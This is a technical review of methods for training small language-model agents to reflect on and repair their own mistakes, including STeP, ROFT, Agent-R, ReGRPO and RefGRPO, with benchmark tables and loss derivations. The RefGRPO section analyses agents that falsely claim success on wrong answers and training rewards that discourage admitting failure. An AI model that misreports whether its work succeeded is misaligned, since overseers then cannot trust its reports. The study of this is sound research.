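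where π is the probability that the model assigns to a step. The first half is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In the second half, δ is 0 for a step that the teacher marked as wrong and 1 for every other step. For the beige bath brush, the steps are:

| Step | Thought and action | Written by | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a bath brush; searches | Student | 1 |
| 2 | Will check the first product; clicks on it | Student | 1 |
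| 3 | Would like to see it in green; clicks "green" | Student | 0 |
| 4 | This does not match the request; clicks "beige" | Teacher | 1 |
| 5 | It meets the requirements; buys it | Student | 1 |

The trajectory therefore adds four terms to the loss:

$$-\log \pi(\text{step 1}) - \log \pi(\text{step 2}) - \log \pi(\text{step 4}) - \log \pi(\text{step 5})$$

This sum leaves out step 3, but the step stays in the context for steps 4 and 5. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to produce the reflection and click "beige" just after clicking "green". Without the mask, training would also make the agent more likely to click "green" when the customer wants beige.

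The mask only stops training from reinforcing the wrong click. It does not make that click less likely, so any reduction in errors has to come from the correct steps in the rest of the data.

In ETO, Song and colleagues let an agent attempt each training task, paired each failed attempt with the expert's trajectory, and trained the model to prefer the expert's. This treats the whole failed attempt as bad, including a sensible opening search. They also tried comparing single steps, but the WebShop score fell from 67.4 to 8.3 out of 100 at the same training settings. (With gentler settings it was 62.8, slightly below plain imitation.) They suspected that their method was misjudging which actions were bad, and suggested that GPT-4 might find the bad ones. STeP uses Qwen for this. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* applies masking to software repair, where a critic model marks the wrong steps in failed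 attempts so that the rest can still serve as training data, whereas STeP discards failed attempts entirely.

### Results

The scores below are average rewards from 0 to 1, with the overall averages as Chen and colleagues printed them:

| Training data for LLaMA2-7B-chat | WebShop | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | SciWorld, familiar | SciWorld, unfamiliar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
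| Half of the expert trajectories | 0.555 | 0.702 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.541 | 0.624 |
| All expert trajectories | 0.565 | 0.688 | 0.652 | 0.650 | 0.611 | 0.636 |
| Half, plus 708 corrected, no mask | 0.595 | 0.816 | 0.719 | 0.620 | 0.576 | 0.665 |
| STeP (half, plus 708 corrected, masked) | 0.618 | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.664 | 0.660 | 0.672 |

STeP beats training on all the expert trajectories in every column, with about 3,500 trajectories instead of 5,618. But the improvement is smaller than the average gain of 9.2% "on all tasks" that Chen and colleagues report. Their own averages (0.672 against 0.636) give 5.7%. The 9.2% matches the mean gain on WebShop and the two unfamiliar test sets (9.4%, 10.3% and 8.0%), which leaves out the familiar tasks, where the gains were 4.1% and 2.2%. The printed averages are also slightly off. The five scores in each row average 0.675 and 0.633, which makes the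 gain 6.7%.

In ALFWorld, where each task is scored 1 or 0, the gains are 0.028 on the familiar set (about 4 more tasks out of 140) and 0.067 on the unfamiliar set (about 9 more out of 134). If two agents each succeed about 70% of the time, the difference between their scores on sets of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.055, so chance could account for either gain. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but the results tables give only averages. All five scores rose, which is some evidence of a real improvement.

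STeP's student scored 0.672 and GPT-4 scored 0.547, but the comparison favours the student, which had trained on thousands of examples of these tasks, while GPT-4 had one example in its prompt. GPT-4's scores are identical to those that Song and colleagues had published a year earlier, so Chen and colleagues probably took them from there. A different test set-up can change a score on a single environment by more than the overall gap between GPT-4 and the student. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4 completed 78% of 50 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 43% and 38% in the STeP comparison, but scored only 36 out of 100 on SciWorld, compared with about 65. Their own 7-billion-parameter agent completed 84% of the ALFWorld tasks in their test and about 59% in Chen and colleagues' test.

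### What the corrections and the mask each contribute

The best evidence for the corrected trajectories comes from a test in which Chen and colleagues added all 708 of them to half of the expert data. This raised the score on unfamiliar SciWorld tasks by 0.119, on WebShop by 0.063 and on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks by 0.052. None of the three scores rose as much when they instead added the other 2,800 expert trajectories, the step that showed the plateau described earlier. The corrected trajectories come from the same tasks as those 2,800, so exposure to new tasks can't explain the difference.

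However, the improvement may have come from the situations in the training data rather than from the reflections. Most steps in a corrected trajectory are the student's own, so the data include situations that this student gets into but an expert might never reach. Training on these could help even if the teacher supplied the right action without explanation. Training on the same trajectories with the reflections deleted and the corrective actions kept would separate the two effects, but the ablations do not include this test.

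The evidence for the mask is weaker. Removing it lowered the score by 0.084 on unfamiliar SciWorld tasks, 0.044 on familiar SciWorld tasks and 0.023 on WebShop. But it raised the score on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 0.716 to 0.816, or about 14 more tasks out of 140, a bigger change than either of STeP's ALFWorld gains over imitation. Overall, the mask raised the score by about 0.01.

Chen and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld tolerates wrong actions better, so an agent that has learned some of them explores more. Some evidence supports this. ALFWorld responds to an invalid action with "Nothing happened" and lets the agent try again. SciWorld can be much harsher. In an example from Song and colleagues, an agent that had to find an animal chose to focus on a finger painting and scored zero. But greater tolerance should also help on unfamiliar chores, where the score was 0.719 with or without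 the mask. The unmasked agent may have learned something specific to the familiar tasks, or the jump may be partly luck.

Two further results limit STeP's advantage. Chen and colleagues also trained the small model to imitate experts in one environment at a time. The version trained only on ALFWorld scored 0.822 on unfamiliar chores, well above STeP's 0.719, so plain imitation would have been better for a purely household agent. On WebShop and SciWorld, the single-environment versions scored 0.605 and 0.596, both worse than STeP. STeP's advantage also nearly disappeared when the prompt included a worked example, which the main tests did not use. With the example, STeP averaged 0.543 over WebShop and the two unfamiliar test sets, and imitation averaged 0.537. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's short context window and possible mismatches between the example and the task.

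### Other models and other methods

STeP's gains were much smaller on two other models:

| Environment | Mistral-7B, imitation | Mistral-7B, STeP | LLaMA3-8B, imitation | LLaMA3-8B, STeP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.406 | 0.454 | 0.604 | 0.618 |
| ALFWorld | 0.681 | 0.741 | 0.704 | 0.763 |
| SciWorld | 0.661 | 0.571 | 0.664 | 0.630 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.657 | 0.670 |

Mistral and LLaMA3 both improved at shopping and housework but got worse at science, where LLaMA2-7B had improved. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues appear to have reused the 708 trajectories from LLaMA2-7B. If so, Mistral and LLaMA3 were trained to recover from another model's mistakes, which may help little if their own are different. Generating new trajectories for each model would test this, but it would require running the 110-billion-parameter teacher over thousands of attempts again.

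A higher score on these tasks is poor evidence that an agent has learned to reflect, because training can also produce gains of this size without any reflection. Song and colleagues started from the same LLaMA2-7B-chat, and their method, ETO, raised its average over the same environments from 0.621 with imitation to 0.694. Both that average and the improvement over imitation are higher than STeP's. ETO may not be the better method, since it trained a separate agent for each environment and used a worked example in the prompt. Even so, Chen and colleagues took their data from ETO and left ETO out of their results tables. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, an agent improved from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld by using its own successful attempts as examples in its prompt.

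### Whether the agent learned to notice its errors

The STeP paper does not report, in its main text or appendix, how many of its own errors the trained agent noticed, how many it repaired, or how often it "corrected" a step that was fine. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the agent got more steps right at the first try (*a* in the earlier formula) or became better at detecting errors (*d*) or repairing them (*c*). For example, an agent that clicked "green" less often would score higher even if it never reflected.

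The completion rate, the share of tasks the agent finished before running out of steps or context, comes closest to direct evidence. It rose from 0.707 with imitation to 0.754 with STeP, even though reflections take up steps and context. The agent could have achieved this by escaping from loops more often or by getting into fewer of them. A count of reflections in the test trajectories would have helped, as would a test that planted errors and recorded the agent's next step. RefGRPO, a later method, directly scores the agent's judgment of its own work.

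The training data give some reason to expect few false alarms. The 708 trajectories contain at most about 1,400 corrections, while the expert half holds roughly 29,000 steps, based on the average lengths in Song and colleagues. Corrections therefore make up fewer than one in 20 of the steps the student trains on. But this may also leave the agent too reluctant to reflect.

There is better evidence about the teachers, and it is not flattering. Chen and colleagues had two of the candidate teachers attempt the test tasks themselves and review their own steps in the same way:

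| Model | WebShop | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | SciWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B | 0.536 | 0.719 | 0.221 |
| Qwen1.5-110B, reviewing itself | 0.429 | 0.793 | 0.227 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.589 | 0.252 | 0.618 |
| LLaMA3-70B, reviewing itself | 0.262 | 0.237 | 0.441 |

Reviewing every step made four of the six scores worse, two of them drastically. Each correction uses up a step, which is a disadvantage in WebShop, where the limit is 10 steps, but the pattern also resembles GPT-4 changing correct answers to wrong ones in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues conclude from this test that their student outperforms the teacher's self-reflection. That holds for WebShop and SciWorld but not for ALFWorld, where the self-reviewing Qwen scored 0.793 and the student 0.719.

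Such an unreliable reviewer could still produce useful training data, probably because only attempts that earned a perfect score from the environment went into the training set. This filter removed most of the trajectories that bad corrections had ruined, protecting the teacher much as the answer key protected GPT-4. The trained student has no such protection, so if it wrongly decides that its last step was a mistake, it acts on that belief and gets a lower score.

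Chen and colleagues accept that STeP depends on a stronger model, since a small one cannot yet generate enough good trajectories by itself. They argue that how effectively the student learns from a teacher matters more than whether the teacher is a separate model. As partial support, students trained with LLaMA3-70B or Qwen2-72B still beat plain imitation, even though these teachers produced fewer usable trajectories than Qwen1.5-110B. But all three teachers are at least ten times the student's size, so this shows only that the choice among large teachers is not critical. Chen and colleagues left the harder test, in which the small agent learns from its own feedback, for future work.

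## Training a small agent on reflections it wrote itself

In September 2026, Light and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran a version of that harder test with a 4-billion-parameter model. Their method, Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning (ROFT), uses no teacher. The agent attempts a programming task, writes a short account of what it did, and trains only on that account. Unlike an agent using Reflexion, it gets no notes in its prompt on later attempts, so anything it has learned must be in its weights.

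### What the agent writes and what it trains on

The tasks come from real software projects. The agent reads a bug report, searches and edits the code, runs commands and submits a change, which a set of tests then checks. One round of training works like this:

1. The agent makes 64 attempts.
2. After each attempt, the same model receives the task, a shortened record of its thoughts, commands and their outputs, its final change, and the test results. It writes four separate retrospections.
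3. The researchers fine-tune the model on these retrospections, up to 256 in all.
4. The updated model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The prompt requires one paragraph in which the agent names an assumption or decision that mattered, gives the evidence for or against it, says what would have been right if it was wrong, and describes the situations in which the lesson applies. The prompt also includes a warning that an agent can pass the tests despite some wrong decisions, or fail them despite some right ones.

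In one example, a Python library crashed whenever a database model had a column called "session", because an internal function used the same name for one of its parameters. The agent renamed the parameter only in that function, and its fix passed 22 of 23 tests. In its retrospection, the agent wrote that it had overlooked a second function with the same problem and should have renamed the parameter in both. This was fairly easy to diagnose, since the name of the failed test includes the name of the second function.

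Let *h* be everything the model reads before writing, *y* a retrospection, and *T* the total number of tokens in the batch of retrospections. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{(h,y)}\sum_{j}\log \pi(y_j \mid h, y_{<j})$$

ROFT includes the attempt only in *h*, so it never trains on the actions. In the bath brush purchase, STeP masks the click on "green" and trains on the other four steps, while ROFT would mask all five and train on a paragraph of retrospection written afterwards. The retrospections come from both successful and failed attempts, and nobody checks whether their explanations are correct.

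The training text also includes the reasoning that the model writes before its paragraph. The 255 retrospections in one batch averaged about 840 tokens. GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, labelled about a third of the tokens as describing evidence, 12% as giving a correction and 10% as stating a reusable lesson.

### How much the agent improved

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on 767 tasks and tested it on two others sets of tasks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, where a fix often involves several files. They trained the same model with GRPO for comparison:

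| Qwen3.5-4B | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro (731 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.2% | 23.9% |
| GRPO, 40 updates | 48.0% | 25.3% |
| ROFT, 20 updates | 49.2% | 29.0% |

The 29.0% for ROFT on SWE-bench Pro comes from the body of the paper, which reports 212 of 731 tasks solved. The abstract gives 26.8%. If the lower figure is right, ROFT's lead over GRPO on this benchmark is about 11 tasks instead of 27.

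On SWE-bench Verified, ROFT solved 25 more tasks than the untrained model but only six more than GRPO, a gap that could easily disappear if the same agents were run again. ROFT trained much faster, reaching 49.0% after 1.29 hours, while GRPO took 8.30 hours to reach 48.0% on the same number of graphics cards. Light and colleagues kept only training tasks that the untrained model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which favoured GRPO. With the larger Qwen3.5-9B, ROFT solved 58.8% of SWE-bench Verified and GRPO 55.8%, both after 20 updates.

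ROFT can also learn from tasks where GRPO gets no signal because every attempt fails. Light and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on single tasks that it had failed 64 times out of 64. After 40 updates, the copies solved one task 1.75% of the time, another 3.29% and a third 0.73%. The model may have had some chance of success from the start, because a model that solves a task 1.75% of the time would still fail 64 times in a row about one time in three. The improvement is clearer on a fourth task, where the success rate rose from 2 in 64 (about 3%) to 12%.

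### Whether the explanations made the difference

Any training on a model's own output might help a little, for instance by making it more consistent or more used to the format of the tasks. The controls give some idea of how much of the gain came from the retrospections. All these figures are for Qwen3.5-4B on SWE-bench Verified:

| What the agent trained on | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Its own retrospections (ROFT) | 49.2% |
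| Its own retrospections, written without the final verdict | 49.2% |
| A fixed set of retrospections by the untrained model on its own attempts | 48.0% |
| Retrospections by the untrained model on the current agent's attempts | 47.4% |
| Its own attempts, successful or not | 47.0% |
| Its own critiques and revisions, if the revision passed | 46.8% |
| Critiques by a teacher, gpt-6-luna | 46.0% |
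| Second attempts that succeeded after a reflection | 45.6% |
| Nothing (untrained) | 44.2% |

The fifth row casts doubt on the claim that explanation is what matters. An agent trained only to reproduce its own attempts, including the failures, gained 2.8 points, compared with ROFT's 5. Its data came from the untrained model and never changed, so the fairest comparison is with the third row, which also used a fixed set. The agent trained on retrospections in that row scored one point higher, or five tasks. ROFT's full lead depends on new attempts and new retrospections as the agent improves, so a fair test of the explanations would give the imitating agent new attempts too.

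The teacher's critiques produced less than half the gain of the small model's own retrospections. This is notable because in STeP a larger model wrote all the corrections. Light and colleagues suggest that text written by a different model suits the student less well. Another possible reason is that the student trained on the reasoning behind its own retrospections, but saw only the teacher's finished critiques.

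The second row needs careful reading because the abstract says ROFT reached its headline result "without using a verifier", but in that run the agent saw the final test results before writing its reflections. The version without those results also solved 246 tasks, so the agent doesn't seem to need them at that stage. But it could still see the output of every command it had run, including any tests it chose to run. The researchers had also used test results to select the 767 training tasks. And someone using the method would need graded attempts to know when to stop training, since the agent's average training reward peaked at 0.563 after about 18 updates and fell to 0.483 by the 40th.

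### How a paragraph can change an action

Learning to write about code could make a model better at fixing it because, as Light and colleagues point out, the model uses the same weights for both. To predict a sentence about a mistaken edit, the model draws on its internal representation of that edit, and training adjusts the weights that produce this representation.

They tested the effect by asking GPT-6 Astra to label all of the roughly 14,200 steps in 254 recorded attempts as correct or incorrect. Then they checked which steps had become more likely after ten updates. With ROFT, 32% of the correct steps and 21% of the incorrect ones became more likely. With GRPO, which scores each attempt as a whole, the figures were 44% and 45%. ROFT raised the probability of a larger share of correct steps than incorrect ones, even though it trained on none of the correct ones. However, the labels came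 from a single model, and nobody audited them.

The content of the retrospections also affects later behaviour. In another run, the agent was prompted to explain after each success how it could have solved the task more directly. Its later attempts used 12% fewer tokens and 13% fewer turns, although the training had no penalty for length. It also solved slightly fewer tasks in that period, 58.4% compared with 61.6%.

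None of these experiments measured how often the trained agent catches a mistake during an attempt, but some indirect evidence suggests that it mostly learns to make fewer mistakes. After a single update, the model's predictions changed about 3.5 times as much in its reasoning as in the details of its tool calls. They changed more when it was searching and reading files than when it was editing them, and most of all in the first tenth of an attempt. This looks more like better investigation at the start than better repair later. In the earlier formula, ROFT probably raises *a*, the chance of getting a step right, but its effect on *d*, the chance of detecting an error, is unknown.

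### Training on repaired attempts

Before STeP, *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had already used a small model to supply its own corrections. It used two models built from the same base, an agent and a reflector. The agent attempts each training task three times. When an attempt fails, the reflector reads it along with feedback from the environment, such as failed tests, and writes a corrected version. If the environment scores the corrected version as a success, it is added to the training data along with the agent's own successes.

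On ALFWorld's unfamiliar chores, Llama-2-7B succeeded 8.9% of the time with a worked example in its prompt. Training on its own successes raised this to 37.3%, and adding the reflector's repairs raised it to 51.4%. The reflector helped mainly by supplying more data. Without it, the agent solved only 11% of the training tasks, so it had few successes to learn from. The repairs raised that share to 48%. On HotPotQA, where the agent already solved 37% of the training questions by itself, the reflector raised Llama-2-13B's score only from 27.6% to 29.6%.

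However, the agent trains on each repaired attempt as if it had been the first. Its training context leaves out the failed attempt and the feedback, so it learns what to do but gets no practice at correcting a failed attempt. Dou and colleagues normally stop using the reflector after training. In one test they kept it and took a majority vote over three answers and three reflections on them. This scored 32.0% on HotPotQA, compared with 30.8% for a vote over six independent answers, a difference of six questions out of 500. Huang and colleagues had asked for this kind of equal-compute comparison.

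Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R*, put the mistake back into the training data. Their method uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations of a task and concentrates on the promising ones. The result is a tree of attempts that share their early steps and then diverge, some ending in success and others in failure. Training examples come from it in four steps:

1. Take a failed attempt and a successful one that branched off from the same point.
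2. Have the current agent read the failed attempt and pick out the first action it can recognise as wrong.
3. Cut the failed attempt there, and continue with the steps from the successful branch.
4. Train the agent on the combined attempt, then repeat the process with the improved agent.

Suppose one attempt at the bath brush task ends with the agent buying the green brush, and another ends with it buying the beige one. If the agent can tell that clicking "green" was wrong, the combined attempt goes from "green" straight to "beige" and then to the purchase. If it recognises the error only at the checkout page, the correction comes later. Letting the agent choose where the correction goes is meant to match the lesson to what it can already detect. As it gets better at spotting errors, the corrections in its training data can come earlier, which addresses the delay that also worried Chen and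 colleagues.

A splice makes sense only if the successful steps still work after the wrong one. The agent can click "beige" after "green", but if it has bought the wrong brush, it can't spend the same money on the right one. The search also needs a score at the end of each branch and an environment it can reset many times. Yuan and colleagues reported an average gain of 5.59% over other methods in three simulated environments. Dong and colleagues later reproduced Agent-R to compare it with their own method.

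### ReGRPO: rewarding the diagnosis with the repair

Agent-R gives the agent examples of corrections to imitate. *ReGRPO* (Zhang and Shou, 2026) goes further by using reinforcement learning to favour reflections that lead to a successful repair. Its agent, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, answers questions about images and documents using tools such as web search and a file reader.

The small agent first trains on reflections written by GPT-4o rather than its own. GPT-4o takes correct tool calls from existing trajectories and breaks them, for example by changing a file path or choosing an unsuitable tool. For each broken call, it writes a reflection covering the type of error, the evidence for it, and a plan to fix it. The small agent trains on about 16,500 of these records, learning to produce the reflection and the correct call after seeing the failed one.

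According to the main text, the researchers ran the broken calls to obtain real failures. But according to the appendix, they prompted GPT-4o to write the tool's response as well, and some of the examples look invented. In one, an image generator replies that it "does not access historical temperature records". In another, a call with a misspelled file path returns a description of traffic signs, where a real tool would more likely report a missing file. An agent trained on such responses may learn to expect a failed call to return an explanation of what went wrong.

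In the reinforcement-learning stage, the method compares groups of five short attempts at a single step. An attempt ends if the first call works. Otherwise it continues with a reflection and one more call. The reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{success}\} - 0.1\,C$$

where *C* grows with the length of the reflection and is zero if there is none. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average. Here is an invented group in which every reflection has a *C* of 0.5:

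| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right call at once (two attempts) | 1.00 | +0.43 |
| Wrong call, reflection, right call (one attempt) | 0.95 | +0.38 |
| Wrong call, reflection, wrong call (two attempts) | −0.05 | −0.62 |

Training makes a reflection more likely if it leads to a repair and less likely if it doesn't. But as in ordinary GRPO, the wrong first call in the second row would also become more likely. STeP's mask avoids this. In ReGRPO, the agent's only incentive to get the call right the first time is a slightly higher reward for not using a reflection.

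Zhang and Shou tested the agent on GTA, a set of 229 tasks with images, and GAIA, which mainly involves documents. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Training | GTA | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successful trajectories | 53.9 | 17.0 |
| Imitation of GPT-4o's reflections and corrections | 58.6 | 19.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without reflections | 64.5 | 18.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with free-form reflections | 65.3 | 21.4 |
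| ReGRPO | 67.7 | 23.4 |

On GTA, reinforcement learning without reflections accounts for almost 11 of the 14 points gained over the first row. Reflection matters more on GAIA, where it accounts for over 4 of the 6 points gained. The three-part format beats free-form reflection by about 2 points on both benchmarks, a difference of only around five tasks on GTA. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 57.1 on GTA and 33.4 on GAIA, so the small agent is ahead of it on GTA but well behind on GAIA.

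The trained agent still doesn't decide when to reflect. A fixed rule starts a reflection if a tool reports an error, if it returns nothing, or if the agent's confidence in its call is below its average for the earlier steps. The first two conditions are clear external feedback. The third is meant to catch silent failures, but it is crude because an ordinary step will fall below a running average about half the time. The confidence score is also based only on the probabilities of the words in the call, so if a tool gives a fluent answer about the wrong object, that answer cannot lower the score for the call that produced it.

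### Is the ability there before any of this training?

A small model might already be able to reflect but rarely do it, in which case training would mainly have to bring the behaviour out. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) looked for reflection in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with ordinary pretraining, and compared it with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its R1 reasoning model. Both models answered MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems that involve no tools, environment or actions to undo.

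The pretrained model reflected in about 0.6% of its answers, or three out of 500, while the fine-tuned model did so in nearly all of its own. When Zhu and colleagues cut off the fine-tuned model's solutions just before the word "wait" and had the pretrained model continue them, the pretrained model reflected 18.6% of the time.

They also compared the two models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token and uses to predict the next one. They collected the states at tokens just before a reflection, and at identical tokens (a full stop, for example) with no reflection in the next 100 tokens. The two groups formed separate clusters in both models. Subtracting the average of one group from the average of the other gives a direction associated with reflection, which the researchers could strengthen or suppress without further training. Strengthening it made a model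 reflect more and raised accuracy by as much as 12% on some benchmarks. Suppressing it made a model reflect less and shortened answers by over 32% in the best case, with no significant loss of accuracy.

Some of this may have a simple explanation. A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given, so a solution in the style of a reasoning model may just make "wait" a natural next word. The hidden states should also differ somewhat, since a state that leads to "wait" can't be the same as one that leads to something else. The rise in accuracy is harder to explain this way, and it fits the result from *Self-Correction Bench*, where adding "Wait" had a similar effect.

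The example of spontaneous reflection that Zhu and colleagues give is less encouraging. The task is to find the first term of a sequence of whole numbers whose 13th term is 2016. The pretrained model writes that it will "reconsider" how the terms are related, continues for several more steps, and answers 2, but the correct answer is 504. The model had the habit of reconsidering before anyone trained it to reason, but on this problem it lacked the skill to benefit from doing so.

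None of these studies tested whether strengthening the same direction makes an agent catch errors like the green brush or just makes it hesitate over correct steps.

### What has to come from outside

These methods reduce the need for a stronger model, but each takes something else from outside the agent:

| Method | Source of the reflection or repair | What training requires from outside |
|---|---|---|
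| Re-ReST | A second model with the same base | Feedback on each failure, and a score for each repair |
| Agent-R | The agent finds the error, and search supplies the repair | An environment that resets, and a score for each branch |
| ReGRPO | GPT-4o at first, then the agent | Known correct calls, and a success signal |
| ROFT | The agent | Outputs from its tools, and test results to choose the tasks |

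ROFT comes closest to an agent learning by itself, and it works on coding tasks, which suit this approach. Code either runs or produces an error, and an agent can write its own tests, so it has solid evidence for its retrospection even if it isn't told whether it succeeded. In the shop, an agent that didn't notice it had bought the wrong colour would probably write a confident account of a successful purchase and then train on it.

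A small model can therefore learn from its own experience to do better on its next attempt, provided the environment shows it what went wrong.

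## RefGRPO: rewarding an agent for judging correctly whether it succeeded

RefGRPO, a method from June 2026, directly rewards an agent for accurately judging its finished work. STeP, Agent-R and ROFT do not; the first two train an agent to make corrections, and ROFT trains it to explain what happened. Zhu (2026), in *Closing the Reflection Gap*, trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to write a database query, read the result and state whether the answer was right. After this training, the agents rarely doubted a right answer. However, calculations from the published figures show that the 7-billion-parameter agent also flagged far fewer of its wrong answers than one trained in the ordinary way.

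### Judging a query by its result

The agent's task is to turn a plain-language question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For example, the question might be which customers placed an order in March. The agent reasons about the question and writes a query, and the database returns a list of names or an error message. The agent then gives a verdict of 1 if it judges that the query answered the question and 0 otherwise. The training program scores the answer separately, and the agent never sees that score while it works.

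An error message is easy to judge, but a list of names is harder, because a query that mistakenly selects customers by delivery date instead of order date also returns a plausible list.

In the single-turn tests, the agent writes one query. In the multi-turn tests, it has up to six turns, so it can rewrite a query that went wrong, and only its last verdict counts. Zhu trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models and Llama-3.2-3B on 4,660 problems. The test questions came from four versions of the Spider benchmark and the development set of the BIRD benchmark. The scores below are averages over these five sets.

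### Overconfidence, underconfidence and the Chow score

A verdict can be wrong in two ways, and Zhu measures each with its own rate:

- **Overconfidence** is the share of answers the agent calls right that are wrong.
- **Underconfidence** is the share of answers the agent calls wrong that are right.

An underconfidence rate of 44% means that 44% of the agent's doubts are mistaken, not that it doubts 44% of its right answers. An agent that almost never doubts itself can therefore still have a high rate.

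The Chow score combines accuracy and verdicts in one number. It takes its name from C. K. Chow, who studied classifiers that may decline to answer. The agent gets 1 point for a right answer that it calls right, nothing for a wrong answer that it calls right, and a small credit β for any answer that it flags as wrong:

$$\text{Chow}_\beta = P(\text{called right and is right}) + \beta\,P(\text{called wrong})$$

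An agent that always claims success gets a Chow score equal to its accuracy. Zhu sets β to 0.1, which means the score does very little to discourage false claims of success. An agent with a 15% chance of being right scores higher on average by claiming success (0.15 points) than by admitting doubt (0.1). Designers of cautious systems usually want a stricter rule. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for declining to answer is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the classifier should answer only when it is more than 80% sure.

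### Why an outcome reward punishes an admission of failure

Under GRPO, the verdict gets the same advantage as the rest of the attempt. If the agent fails and says so, training makes the accurate verdict less likely along with the bad query. If it succeeds but wrongly doubts the result, training reinforces the doubt along with the good query. Zhu calls this a credit-assignment mismatch.

The reward for a given outcome doesn't depend on whether the agent's verdict is accurate, so a failed attempt gets the same penalty whether the agent claims success or admits failure. But an agent with any insight admits failure mostly when it has failed. Its admissions are therefore penalized more often than rewarded, and training should gradually make them rarer.

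RefGRPO adds a bonus for an accurate verdict. If *r* is the outcome (1 or 0) and *c* is 1 when the verdict matches it and 0 otherwise, the new reward is

$$\tilde r = r + \alpha\,c$$

The training program already has both the verdict and the outcome, so the bonus requires no second model or human judge. GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages as usual.

Here is a group of four attempts, one of each kind, with α at 0.1:

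| Attempt | Advantage, outcome only | Reward with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, called right | +1.00 | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| Right, called wrong | +1.00 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| Wrong, called wrong | −1.00 | 0.1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, called right | −1.00 | 0.0 | −1.09 |

In a mixed group, the attempt that admits failure still has a clearly negative advantage, which the bonus makes only slightly less negative than that of the attempt that falsely claims success. Training therefore still discourages admitting failure.

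The bonus matters much more when all four attempts fail. Suppose only one of them admits it:

| Attempt | Advantage, outcome only | Reward with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, called wrong (one attempt) | 0 | 0.1 | +1.73 |
| Wrong, called right (three attempts) | 0 | 0.0 | −0.58 |

The agent would learn nothing from this group with an outcome reward alone. The bonus gives the admission as large an advantage as a single success alongside three failures would get in ordinary GRPO. The size of the bonus hardly matters here, since dividing by the standard deviation would turn a bonus of 0.01 into almost the same +1.73.

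The reverse happens when all four attempts succeed but the agent doubts one of them. That attempt gets −1.73 and the others get +0.58. Trained agents solve about three quarters of these problems, so groups where every attempt succeeds are probably much more common than groups where every attempt fails. If so, the agent gets far more practice at trusting right answers than at admitting wrong ones.

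The bonus also lowers accuracy slightly if it stays on throughout training. Zhu therefore sets α to 0.1 for the first two thirds of training and to 0 for the rest.

### The published results

These are the multi-turn results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in percent. "Outcome only" is the same reinforcement learning without the bonus. Reflection accuracy is the share of the agent's verdicts on its own success that match the outcome.

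| Measure | Untrained | Outcome only | RefGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.7 | 75.1 | 76.5 |
| Reflection accuracy | 73.1 | 76.2 | 77.8 |
| Overconfidence | 25.0 | 22.8 | 22.4 |
| Underconfidence | 54.3 | 44.4 | 7.7 |
| Chow score | 66.0 | 73.0 | 76.5 |

The gain in accuracy over outcome-only training is small, and the tables have no error bars, but accuracy rose on all five test sets. Underconfidence changed much more, and Zhu presents this change as the main result. Overconfidence hardly changed. When the agent says its answer is right, it is still wrong more than a fifth of the time.

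In the last row, RefGRPO's Chow score equals its accuracy, which is also what this agent would score if it labeled every answer correct. By the paper's main metric, its verdicts therefore add nothing to its accuracy. After outcome-only training, the verdicts lowered the score by 2.1 points, and RefGRPO removed that loss.

### How many errors the agent flags

The paper does not give the error detection rate for the multi-turn agents, but it follows from the figures above. Let *a* be the accuracy, *x* the wrong answers that the agent flags and *y* the right answers that it flags, all as shares of all answers. The accurate verdicts are the right answers it calls right (*a* − *y*) plus the wrong answers it flags (*x*), so

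$$\text{reflection accuracy} - a = x - y$$

$$\text{Chow score} = a - y + 0.1\,(x + y)$$

For outcome-only training, the equations are *x* − *y* = 1.1 and 0.9*y* − 0.1*x* = 2.1, so *x* ≈ 3.9 and *y* ≈ 2.8. Since 24.9% of the answers are wrong, the agent flags 3.9 out of 24.9, or about 16% of its errors. For RefGRPO, *x* ≈ 1.5 and *y* ≈ 0.2, and 23.5% of the answers are wrong, so the agent flags about 6% of its errors.

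The untrained model needs a different calculation. It gave a valid verdict on only 85.1% of its answers, and Zhu leaves the others out of its reflection accuracy. Applying the equations anyway would suggest that it flagged about 27% of its errors, which is far too high. The underconfidence rate *u* doesn't have this problem, because it is *y* divided by *x* + *y*. Combining it with the second equation gives

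$$x + y = \frac{a - \text{Chow score}}{u - 0.1} = \frac{68.7 - 66.0}{0.543 - 0.1} \approx 6.1$$

Of these 6.1 points, 45.7% are real errors, so *x* ≈ 2.8. The untrained model got 31.3% of the answers wrong, so it flagged about 9% of its errors (2.8 / 31.3).

Per thousand answers, the three versions compare like this:

| Out of 1,000 answers | Untrained | Outcome only | RefGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
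| Right | 687 | 751 | 765 |
| Right but flagged | 33 | 28 | 2 |
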